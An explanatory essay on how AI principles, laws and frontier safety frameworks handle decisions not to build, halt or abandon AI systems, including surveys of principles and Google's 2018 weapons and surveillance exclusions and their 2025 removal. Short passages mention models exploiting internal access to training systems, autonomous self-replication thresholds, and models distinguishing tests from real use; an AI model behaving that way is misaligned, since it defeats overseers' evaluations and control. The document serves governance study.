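# How AI principles documents handle the question of whether to build a system at all

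## What it means to decide against building an AI system

Documents on artificial intelligence (AI) can require a hiring system to be fair, or they can forbid anyone to build it. Under a fairness principle, the developers of software that ranks job applicants gather balanced data, compare the software's errors for men and women, correct what they find, and then sell the product. Under a rule against building the system, no correction would make it acceptable. The European Union comes close to such a rule for one kind of hiring tool. Its AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the face or the voice, at work and in education, and the European Commission's guidelines count recruitment as work, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. Doubts about the science were among the reasons for the ban, but the only exceptions are for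 medical and safety purposes, so even a tool that read every candidate's emotions accurately would be unlawful in a job interview. The ban covers putting such a tool on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not building it. Because it covers use, it applies to employers as well as vendors, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out.

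Governments, companies and professional bodies have published principles, guidelines and policies on AI, and most of the text is about how to build a system well. Fewer passages let someone decide not to build one, or to stop, and they are easy to overlook. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) repeats an earlier finding that most toolkits for responsible AI also assume an organisation has already decided to build.

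### Terms

Chappidi and Singh call an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system *non-development*, and a decision to stop building or using one *abandonment*. A city council that rejects a proposal for a benefits chatbot has chosen non-development. If it instead runs the chatbot for a year and then switches it off, it has abandoned it. Neither term implies praise or blame. Abandonment can spare the public a system that does not work, but it can also end a well-designed one that ran into practical trouble. The motive need not be ethical either, and the reasons Chappidi and Singh collected include money, missing data and legal worries.

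A *halt* is a stop to development that a rule brings about, and a *halt clause* is the passage in a policy or law that requires or permits development to stop under stated conditions. A clause that only permits a company to stop adds little, since the company could have stopped anyway. A *use ban* excludes one application of AI, however good the system is, but leaves the underlying technique alone. EU law, for example, bans emotion recognition at work and in education but treats it elsewhere as high-risk, which means lawful under strict conditions. A *moratorium* suspends an activity for many actors at once, for a fixed time or until they meet certain conditions. Usage varies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses "halt" for a stop that governments coordinate to end the advance of AI capabilities worldwide, which is a moratorium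 as defined here.

The collective version needs its own name because people who refuse alone are often told that somebody else will build the system anyway, and may do it worse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, addresses this argument for large models that developers adapt to many tasks. It answers partly by appealing to integrity, saying that it matters whether we build the bad model ourselves, even if another team would have built it. That gives an engineer a reason to refuse, but it doesn't reduce the number of bad models. The survey also concedes that once one company builds the best version of a dubious system, its rivals lose ground by abstaining, so when not to build becomes a question for a whole profession as well as for individuals.

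The same survey broadens the idea of refusal to include rejecting the default way of working, for instance by making models cheaper to run instead of larger, so the choice need not be a plain yes or no. This is a fair description of research, but taken far enough, it would make almost any choice of topic a refusal, and the narrower definitions are easier to apply to a text.

### When a refusal can come

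A developer can decide against an AI system at the proposal stage, during data collection, during training, while using the system internally, or at release. Deciding at the proposal stage takes a few meetings and leaves only the idea for anyone to sell, steal or revive.

During data collection, people gather, clean and label the examples from which the system will learn. An organisation that stops at this stage has spent money on wages but keeps the dataset, which may be used in another project. Outsiders can also refuse at this stage, at least in principle. The Stanford group argued that people should be able to indicate how they do not want their data used, and to revoke consent when developers pursue a use that nobody had in mind when it was given.

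Training is the expensive part of building an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first phase of training a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and faster since 2020. On that trend, single runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A company that stops halfway can use its chips for other work, but it cannot recover the computing time already used.

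After training a model, a developer may use it inside the company, for instance for programming and AI research, before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment. A company that decides against the system at this stage gives up a working tool as well as its investment, and some of the danger has already begun. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the risks at this stage as including theft, sabotage, and a model exploiting its access to the company's training systems. Whether a promise not to "deploy" a model covers internal use depends on the drafting. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examines more than 20 legal texts and finds that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release.

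A developer can still switch off a released model if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that once the weights are published, nobody can rescind access or monitor what users do with their copies.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that the serious difficulty begins as soon as a dangerous model exists. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Authorities who want to prevent the training can concentrate on large data centres, but once the model exists, they have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Deleting the model does not put them back where they were before training. The weights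 of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies and saved checkpoints across many chips. A developer could delete every one of them and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

This argument is strongest for models so dangerous that a single hidden copy matters. For a council's hiring software, an ordinary audit would probably be enough. The more likely problem there is that someone later revives the software, since Chappidi and Singh found that shelved systems often come back, sometimes with one feature removed.

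Early refusal also has a drawback, because nobody can test a system that does not exist. Barnett grants that nobody currently knows, before a model is trained, what capabilities it will have. This hardly matters if the objection is to a system's purpose, since a proposal for an emotion reader for job interviews makes the purpose plain. But for objections to what a model may turn out to be able to do, the best evidence arrives after the developer has spent most of the money and trained the model.

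### Three families of document

*General principles* are statements of values, such as fairness or privacy, from companies, professional societies and international bodies. Little besides reputation holds these organisations to what they publish. The Stanford group observed in 2021 that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, had an ethics statement, but that AI had no widely accepted oath like the one doctors take, no regulator like the US drug regulator, and no official ethics review like that for research on human subjects.

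*Government rules and guidelines* vary in force. Regulators and courts enforce laws, including through fines. Guidelines set out how a government reads the law or would like developers to act, and a developer who ignores them breaks no law unless a statute imposes the same duty. The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the original bans have applied since February 2025, but the requirements for a list of high-risk uses begin only in December 2027. The ban on emotion readers therefore already applies to employers in the EU, while the detailed rules on hiring software, such as programs that rank CVs, do not yet apply. Legislators postponed those rules when they amended the Act in May 2026, less than two years after its publication. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models falls between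 a law and a guideline. The Commission offers it as a practical way to comply, but following it does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following official standards would.

*Frontier safety frameworks* are policies in which the developers of the most capable models set out how they will manage severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. The report describes risk management in the field as largely voluntary, with a few governments beginning to make parts of it a legal requirement. For example, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for developers to send regulators reports that bear on the internal use of their models.

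*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger security or tighter controls on deployment. Barnett and colleagues also list a halt to development among the possible consequences, giving the example of a model that can replicate itself autonomously. Regulators often use computing power as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Capability thresholds work only for dangers that tests detect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict risk in the real world, and that models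 now more often distinguish a test from real use. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated step, such as a training run or a release. The British nuclear industry has had safety cases since 1965, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts, and other industries followed. Requiring a safety case first shifts the burden of proof, because work waits until the developer has made the argument, rather than continuing until somebody finds a danger, as it does under a threshold. Missing evidence then counts against going ahead.

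### Five questions to put to a clause

Texts this different can be compared by asking the same five questions of each: what triggers the refusal, what must stop (the scope), who decides that the trigger has occurred, who can amend the rule, and what ends the stop. The following clause is invented, but a company could plausibly adopt it.

> If testing shows that a model can attack an electricity grid without human help, the company will pause training of that model. The safety committee judges the test results. Training may resume once adequate safeguards are in place. The board may amend this policy.

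A test result, rather than the danger itself, triggers the clause, so the clause never takes effect if the testers skip the test or run it badly. The words "without human help" also exclude a model that needs a little help from a novice, which some readers would consider just as alarming.

Barnett and colleagues distinguish the power to restrict training, post-training (the later refinement of a model) and inference (running it). This clause restricts only training and, arguably, post-training. Staff could still use the latest saved version of the paused model every day, and could start training another one.

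On the third question, the clause looks firm. The committee judges the evidence, and the pause then follows automatically because the company "will" pause, rather than "may". But this strict trigger is much less useful when the text doesn't specify who appoints the committee or who can dismiss its members, and when the board can amend the policy without notice and without publishing the change. The board could raise the threshold in the week the results arrive.

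The end condition is the weakest part. It doesn't define "adequate" or specify who judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and it sets no date for a review. It is also written as if training will eventually resume, with no provision for abandoning it.

As it stands, the clause is a *unilateral commitment*, a promise that the company keeps whatever its competitors do. If the board added the words "unless a competitor has already trained a comparable model", the promise would become a *conditional commitment*, which binds only if competitors behave in a stated way. Defenders of such wording usually appeal to *marginal risk*, the risk that one developer adds to the risk that others create anyway. They argue that a pause may achieve little if the dangerous model already exists elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects to a marginal-risk provision in one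 developer's framework because it makes the risk the company will tolerate depend on other companies, when the company should have fixed that level beforehand. The added words would also require the safety committee to find out what a rival has trained, which the rival has good reason to keep secret.

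## What surveys of AI principles found about the option not to build

Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and campaign groups published so many sets of AI principles that several research teams collected them to find out what they had in common. None of the teams set out to study whether the documents allow for not building a system. Their lists of topics are still relevant, because researchers who sort hundreds of passages by subject should notice any subject that comes up often.

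### Four surveys and their categories

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) grouped the ethical principles in 84 documents under eleven headings, none of which is about declining to build a system. The nearest labels are "precaution" and "prevention", which they filed under non-maleficence (avoiding harm). They found the documents through lists of links, web searches and citations, and ended the search in April 2019. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, taking the labels from the texts instead of a prepared list. Of the 3,457 tags, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted these into the eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each.

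Jobin and colleagues found that the documents mostly propose to address harm through technical measures and oversight, such as built-in security, tests and audits. Many documents imply that some damage is unavoidable and say developers should assess, reduce or mitigate the risk. A handful state that AI should never cause foreseeable or unintentional harm. Taken literally, this would rule out many products, since few developers can promise that nobody will ever be hurt by accident. Jobin and colleagues note the conflict between avoiding harm at all costs and balancing risks against benefits, and find it unclear how to resolve conflicts between principles.

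Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reviewed a smaller set of 36 documents and identified eight principles. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the eight as similar to the headings Jobin's team found, which suggests that refusing to build had no heading of its own in Fjeld's review either.

To draw finer distinctions, Schiff's team scored 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019, on 25 topics. Each topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was mentioned in passing, and 2 if it was treated in substance. Two people coded every document separately and then settled their differences. The topics the article discusses range from privacy to cultural sensitivity, but they don't include the option not to build. The closest would have been how organisations decide what to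 fund and which projects to develop, which the team considered recording. They dropped this and some related categories because the documents dealt with them "inconsistently, vaguely, and rarely", and they remark that the absence may itself be a finding.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines on 22 issues, generally marking an issue only where a guideline gave it at least a paragraph. The table has no row for the option not to build a system, though it includes one issue marked for only a single guideline, hidden costs such as energy and low-paid data labelling. Hagendorff also listed subjects he thought the guidelines had wrongly neglected, among them machine consciousness and industry funding of university research, but he didn't include non-development. The closest item on his list is that no guideline deals in detail with where algorithms decide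 better or worse than people do. A council would need to consider that question to make a sensible choice about whether to build a benefits chatbot, for example.

### What a missing category can show

These results suggest that refusing to build was not a common theme in the documents. Jobin's team drew its categories from the texts, and Schiff's team considered project decisions as a candidate category, so one of them would probably have noticed such a theme.

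AI principles documents can contain refusals that the surveys' results don't show. Both Jobin's team and Hagendorff included Google's principles of June 2018, which came with a list of uses that the company ruled out, but neither ended up with a category for such lists. This is because sorting passages by the value at stake puts a promise to make weapons safer and a promise to make no weapons together under harm or military use.

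The samples also have gaps. Jobin's and Schiff's teams left out legislation, where binding bans are found, and Jobin's, Schiff's and Hagendorff's collections all closed in 2019, years before the EU's AI Act and the first frontier safety frameworks. Published principles are also a poor record of behaviour, because an organisation may turn down proposals every month without writing a principle about it. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that internal policies and unpublished notes could differ from what is published. To measure how often principles allow for refusal, researchers would have to define refusal in advance and reread the documents for it, noting what triggers each refusal and who decides.

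### The argument that principles only debate design

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark made a more direct argument about the missing option not to build. They read seven public statements from bodies including OpenAI, the industry-led Partnership on AI and the police-equipment company Axon. They used frame analysis, which identifies the problems and solutions a text treats as common sense and those it leaves out.

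"Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer", a study of public statements on AI ethics, found that the statements accept that designers build values into technology but treat the arrival of AI as settled. On that assumption, ethics becomes a matter of designing the systems well, and technical and legal experts are the natural people to supervise it. The paper reports "little sense from these documents that AI/ML can be limited or constrained" (ML is machine learning), and suggests that the involvement of AI companies may be part of the reason. It compares the result to conventional business ethics and contrasts it with movements such as prison abolitionism, which question whether an institution should exist.

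The surveys lend this some support. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in 17 of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff surveyed, and he was struck that the most popular issues are the ones for which engineers have, or could develop, a technical fix. Schiff and colleagues saw the same emphasis in company documents. Government documents focused more on economic growth and unemployment, and many named innovation as a primary goal, sometimes presenting ethics as an obstacle to it. A government that wants more AI has its own reason to say little about not building it, whether or not companies helped draft its documents.

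Seven statements is a small sample for so broad a claim, and most of the bodies that issued them were made up of technologists and AI firms. The timing also favoured the thesis, because the newest statement dates from May 2018 and the sample leaves out Google's principles, which list excluded uses. Greene and colleagues mention that Google's principles came out too late to include.

The Asilomar AI Principles are a useful test because they were not in that sample. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published them in January 2017. They share their name with the 1975 conference on the risks of recombinant DNA. Hagendorff counts twelve issues in their 646 words, as many as in a White House report of more than 22,000 words. That leaves about fifty words per issue, too few to set out a trigger, a decision-maker and an end condition for a halt. Jobin and colleagues cite the principles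 among the documents that ask for risks to be mitigated, which fits the thesis. Hagendorff also marks them under a heading that combines dual use, the military and an AI arms race. This fits the thesis less clearly, because restraint in an arms race limits how much people build as well as how they build it.

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, issued by the Université de Montréal, was in Greene's sample. Greene et al. cite it as evidence for their reading because it assumes that developers should be creating "moral machines". Hagendorff found that it is the only one of his 21 guidelines to address democratic control of AI, and the only one that explicitly prohibits using AI systems to impose a way of life on people. He gives China's social scoring as an example. Like the EU's ban on emotion readers in job interviews, the prohibition limits what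 a system may be used for, so making the scores more accurate would not make the system comply.

The thesis describes most of these documents fairly but is too strong for the Montréal text. Even that text's prohibition has little force. Jobin and colleagues list the declaration's audience as the public, developers and policymakers, and a university cannot compel any of them.

It is uncertain whether a firmer text would change what engineers do. Hagendorff reports an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, who gave eleven ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics did not answer any scenario significantly differently from those who had not. The scenario topics Hagendorff lists, such as code quality and honesty towards customers, don't include whether to take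 on a project at all, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about refusal.

### The case for refusing, and what refusal costs

Critics outside the principles movement have argued for refusal more openly. Greene and colleagues recount a dispute over facial recognition. Researchers had shown that the technology had difficulty recognising people of colour, particularly Black people, and Microsoft responded by working to improve its accuracy across skin tones. Nabil Hassein, a technologist and organiser, asked whose interests machines would serve if they could reliably identify Black people. The sociologist Alondra Nelson warned against confusing inclusion in surveillance with justice. Their point is that making a system more accurate, as a fairness principle demands, may make it more harmful to people whom the police already watch closely.

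Other researchers start from systems that cannot do what their makers claim. According to Chappidi and Singh, Raji and colleagues catalogued the ways AI products fail to function, and urged organisations to think critically about what AI can and cannot do. Kernahan and colleagues traced some failures to the *target variable*, the thing a model is supposed to predict. For example, a developer who wants to predict criminality cannot measure it directly, so they train the model on a stand-in, such as arrest records, and then test it against the same records. The model may score well even if its predictions reflect where the police patrol more than who commits crimes, and more data of the same kind would not help. Chappidi and Singh found one criminality predictor that its makers abandoned only after building it.

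Hagendorff treats refusal as a matter of character. He wants developers to explore other ways of doing their work, including declining a task completely, and says this takes courage. He also rejects the idea that ethics exists to stop or prohibit things, and wants it to widen people's freedom of action. The two positions are compatible if refusal is left to each developer's conscience rather than required by a rule, but somebody else may then build the system anyway.

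The usual reply is that not building a system also harms the people it would have helped. In a study summarised by Chappidi and Singh, Mun and colleagues asked members of the public to imagine the effects of *not* developing various AI tools. The participants were wary of treating technology as the answer to every problem, but they also feared losing the benefits of some uses.

The strength of this reply depends on the objection it answers. It has almost no force when a system cannot work, because there is no benefit to lose. But it is hard to know which systems cannot work. AI can now do many things that looked out of reach when the surveys closed, although a more capable model still cannot supply a measurement that nobody has. Facial recognition may have real benefits, but they can go to people other than those it harms, and adding up the benefits does not answer Hassein's question. The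 reply is strongest when work on a sound and useful system stops for lack of money or staff, as happens with some projects.

### What stops projects in practice

Chappidi and Singh looked for abandoned systems in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that records how the responsible organisation reacted, using words such as "scrapped", "halted" and "withdrawal", and found 143 entries. They removed 52 in which the system was not really AI or had not really been abandoned. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases, or 85%, the organisation abandoned the system after deployment. Only 5% ended at the proposal stage and another 5% during a pilot.

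The database records controversies, and a proposal rejected in a meeting rarely causes one, so the 5% doesn't measure how often organisations reject AI proposals. To find less public cases, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who commission, build or oversee AI systems, recruiting them through professional networks such as LinkedIn. They kept 28 responses, which described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have been stopped. The table compares the reasons in the public cases with those in the 12 abandoned projects. Most cases had more than one reason.

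| Reason for abandonment | Public cases (of 91) | Surveyed projects (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from stakeholders | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Problems in development | 23–26 | 11 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3–10 | 8 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 6 |

The ranges reflect slightly different counts in different parts of Chappidi and Singh's paper. Their summary of the survey also pools the 12 abandoned projects with the 5 that continued, so it includes reasons for stopping a project even where the project went ahead.

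Part of the large contrast between the columns comes from the sources. Journalists and campaigners can see that a system discriminates but not what its budget is, while an employee may know that the data never arrived without thinking of a privacy worry as the cause. Twelve projects from a self-selected group cannot establish proportions for the industry, but the survey does show that refusals outside the public record exist and can come early. Only one of the twelve, a chatbot for public assistance applications, had reached deployment. Four stopped while the team was still working out what problem the system should solve. One of those four was meant to flag high-risk labour operations in fishing, but the team could not get reliable records of which vessels were offenders.

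Johnson and colleagues had earlier studied 40 public cases and described a common six-stage process, which they call a campaign to abandon an algorithm. Chappidi and Singh object that this treats abandonment as a reaction to harm or the threat of it, and mostly covers systems already in use. The objection is fair, but the two studies agree about the public cases. Stakeholder pressure played a part in about half of the 91 cases, often through a backlash on social media, criticism from civil rights groups or an investigation by journalists. When a system is publicly abandoned for ethical reasons, outside pressure has usually contributed, and the system has usually been running for some time.

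The cases that Chappidi and Singh excluded include several systems that continued elsewhere or came back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later continued operating in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept the software. Three of the surveyed organisations found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work, so they could still end up using a system after abandoning their own.

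Chappidi and Singh conclude that people who want fewer harmful systems should appeal to reasons organisations already act on. A toolkit could require a team to write down the full cost of collecting data and maintaining the system before work starts, and the total might stop a project that an ethical objection alone would not. This seems sensible for a council or a hospital, but it is less effective for a company with plenty of money, and it stops working once the price falls. Respondents said their organisations might return to shelved projects given "more time" or "better employee bandwidth", conditions that have nothing to do with whether the system is a good idea.

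Most respondents knew of no specific process for deciding whether to build. One had warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might produce false information. The client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the project went ahead.

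## Company bans on particular uses: Google's list, 2018 to 2025

Google's list of excluded uses, for which the surveys had no category, grew out of a dispute over one military contract. In April 2017 Bob Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up a team called Project Maven to bring machine learning into military intelligence. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), assigned the team a first task of automating part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts had millions of hours of video to get through, and the software would detect and classify objects and alert a person. The Department of Defense said the immediate focus was on 38 classes of object.

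Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven in September 2017, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). In March 2018, a spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (Fortune, 2018). In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, many employees still objected to helping with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes". They demanded that Google cancel Maven and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (The Washington Times, 2018). More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and at least a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics also called on Google to end the contract (The Intercept, 2018).

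On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. She reportedly conceded that the backlash was the reason. Google let the contract run until it expired in March 2019 rather than cancel it. The company published its AI Principles later in June 2018, in response to the demand for a policy.

### The four exclusions

Google's 2018 principles listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that the company would "not design or deploy". The list of exclusions covered design, unlike the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, which doesn't cover building the systems. The exclusions had no end date, but only Google could judge whether one applied to a project or amend the text.

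The first exclusion was for technologies likely to cause "overall harm". The word "overall" means that harms are weighed against benefits, since a product that hurts some people may help many more. Google explained in the next sentence that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The first of the seven objectives already contained almost the same test, so this exclusion added very little.

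The second ban, the firmest, ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It clearly excluded a missile guidance system, and no benefit could justify an exception. Its application to other military software was less clear. The main purpose of software that finds vehicles in drone footage is arguably surveillance, and a person still decides whether to attack. Google could have argued that a second Maven contract complied with the list, even though the first contract had prompted Google to write the list. The employees' phrase, "warfare technology", would have covered such a contract much more plainly. Google instead named military work that it would continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

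The third exclusion covered surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google named no treaty or standard, and governments disagree about how far they may watch their own citizens, so the company would have had to choose a norm before applying it. The fourth covered technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This exclusion at least referred to a body of law, but it applied to a system's purpose, not its effects. It would not have covered software for ranking welfare claims that turned out to discriminate, although someone might have excluded that software for causing "overall harm".

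Google added a passage on technologies with many uses. The passage listed four factors Google would consider, none of which ruled anything out: how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use, whether others already offered something similar, how large the impact would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one.

### How Google applied the list

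An early test was JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract that could have run for a decade. Google decided in October 2018 not to bid, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would align with its principles and that parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications (Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*). It also said it would have competed for portions of the work if the Pentagon had accepted several vendors (Android Central, *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*). JEDI is therefore a weak example of refusal on principle, because Google was willing to do some of the work and may not have qualified for the rest.

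The better evidence comes from *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022), which describes the cloud division's two review committees. Iced Tea reviewed building blocks that many customers might use, and Lemonaid reviewed custom systems that a single customer had asked for. Iced Tea reviewed software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Andrew Moore, who ran the division's AI work, worried that managers could use it against union organisers, or that a repressive government could adapt it to track dissidents, and Google was wary of building it. Google also turned down a client who wanted to measure callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, because the software might be biased by race or ethnicity.

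The fullest account of a refusal is in *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report published by Euronews. In September 2020 Google Cloud considered helping a financial firm decide whom to lend to, a market it thought could be worth billions of dollars a year. In October Lemonaid, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against the project. The system would have learned from past lending, and so might have repeated past discrimination. The committee then barred all deals related to creditworthiness until such concerns could be resolved, and told the sales team that the division hoped to build credit products someday.

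This policy is more useful than most published principles because it has a trigger (any deal about creditworthiness), a scope, a body that decides and a condition for ending the halt, which is that research on unfair bias catches up. It doesn't specify who judges when that has happened. The committee based its decision on the second of the seven objectives, which covers unfair bias, rather than on the part of the principles that looked like a ban, which covered uses such as weapons. Developers usually apply a fairness principle by correcting a system, but this committee applied it by rejecting the system altogether.

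Google's company-wide panel, the Advanced Technology Review Council, also held back new services for reading emotions in 2020, partly because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. A review group called Iced Tea later reviewed a service that had been on sale since 2015 and sorted photographs of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

Reuters learned of these decisions from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had good reason to mention refusals that reflected well on them. Critics told Reuters that such committees cannot be truly independent, and that competition limits what they disclose. A few cases also don't establish how often the committees refused. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before. Most concerned putting generative AI into products, and teams could deal with a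 problem by adding filters or refining the model. For realistic images of people, reviewers weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and allowed the technology with tests and filters. They were deciding how to release a product rather than whether to build one, which was the question Lemonaid had decided.

### Facial recognition in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial recognition software to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI ethics board declined because manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy, Euronews reported. Within months, IBM had discontinued its facial recognition service altogether. Amazon kept its facial recognition product but suspended police use of it. People usually call this suspension a moratorium, although it applied only to Amazon.

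IBM's decision was the easiest to apply and to check. Its staff no longer had to judge each customer's purpose, and anyone could see whether the service was still on sale. But IBM also gave up the harmless uses. Amazon kept those, but an outsider would have needed to know who its customers were to confirm that none were police forces. Neither company could stop a police force from buying from someone else. Google's list was broader than either decision because it could exclude products nobody had thought of yet, but applying it therefore took more judgement.

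### The removal in February 2025

By 2023 Google had added a warning that the list "may evolve". On 4 February 2025 the company removed the list from its website. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the removal in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. When they asked why, a spokesperson sent them a new blog post.

In Google's post *Responsible AI*, the executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis gave three reasons for updating the principles but did not mention that Google had removed the list. First, AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Second, bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks. Third, they wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition for AI leadership, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that,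 among other things, "supports national security".

The replacement, Google's *AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It excludes no applications, dropping the earlier bans that were supposed to hold regardless of the benefits. Much as it did in 2018, Google says it will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

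Two days later, *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and the old commitment "clear and bold". The criticism of the new text is sound, though the old text was less clear than that, particularly on surveillance. The 2018 list ruled out any project whose purpose was contrary to human rights law, whereas human rights are now one of several things, along with "user goals", that oversight is supposed to respect. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the US privacy group EPIC, accused the company of breaking its promise. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, which is suggestive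 but doesn't establish a motive.

Google's strongest reason is its point about general-purpose technology, because the list was easiest to apply when a customer wanted a system built for one purpose. The appeal to competition is a serious argument for working with the military, but it implies that the ban on weapons was a mistake, which Google did not say. Common frameworks could replace the list only if they contained similar bans, and the post cites none that do.

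### Military work since the removal

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a staff platform that ran on Google's Gemini models. Daily users rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Google was the platform's main supplier until August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

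In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The military's work on these networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting. According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Legal experts cited in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said the stated limits place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused comparable terms, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's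 products.

The 2018 list may not have prevented this deal. Injuring people is not a chatbot's principal purpose, and Google could have said that it was supplying a general-purpose tool. The "warfighting" prototypes of 2025 would have been harder to defend, because Google had ruled out designing weapons as well as deploying them, though much would have depended on what each prototype did.

Staff protested again, with less effect. More than 560 employees had published a letter against such a deal hours before news of it broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and the letter later reached about a thousand signatures. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point out that several competitors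 had accepted similar terms.

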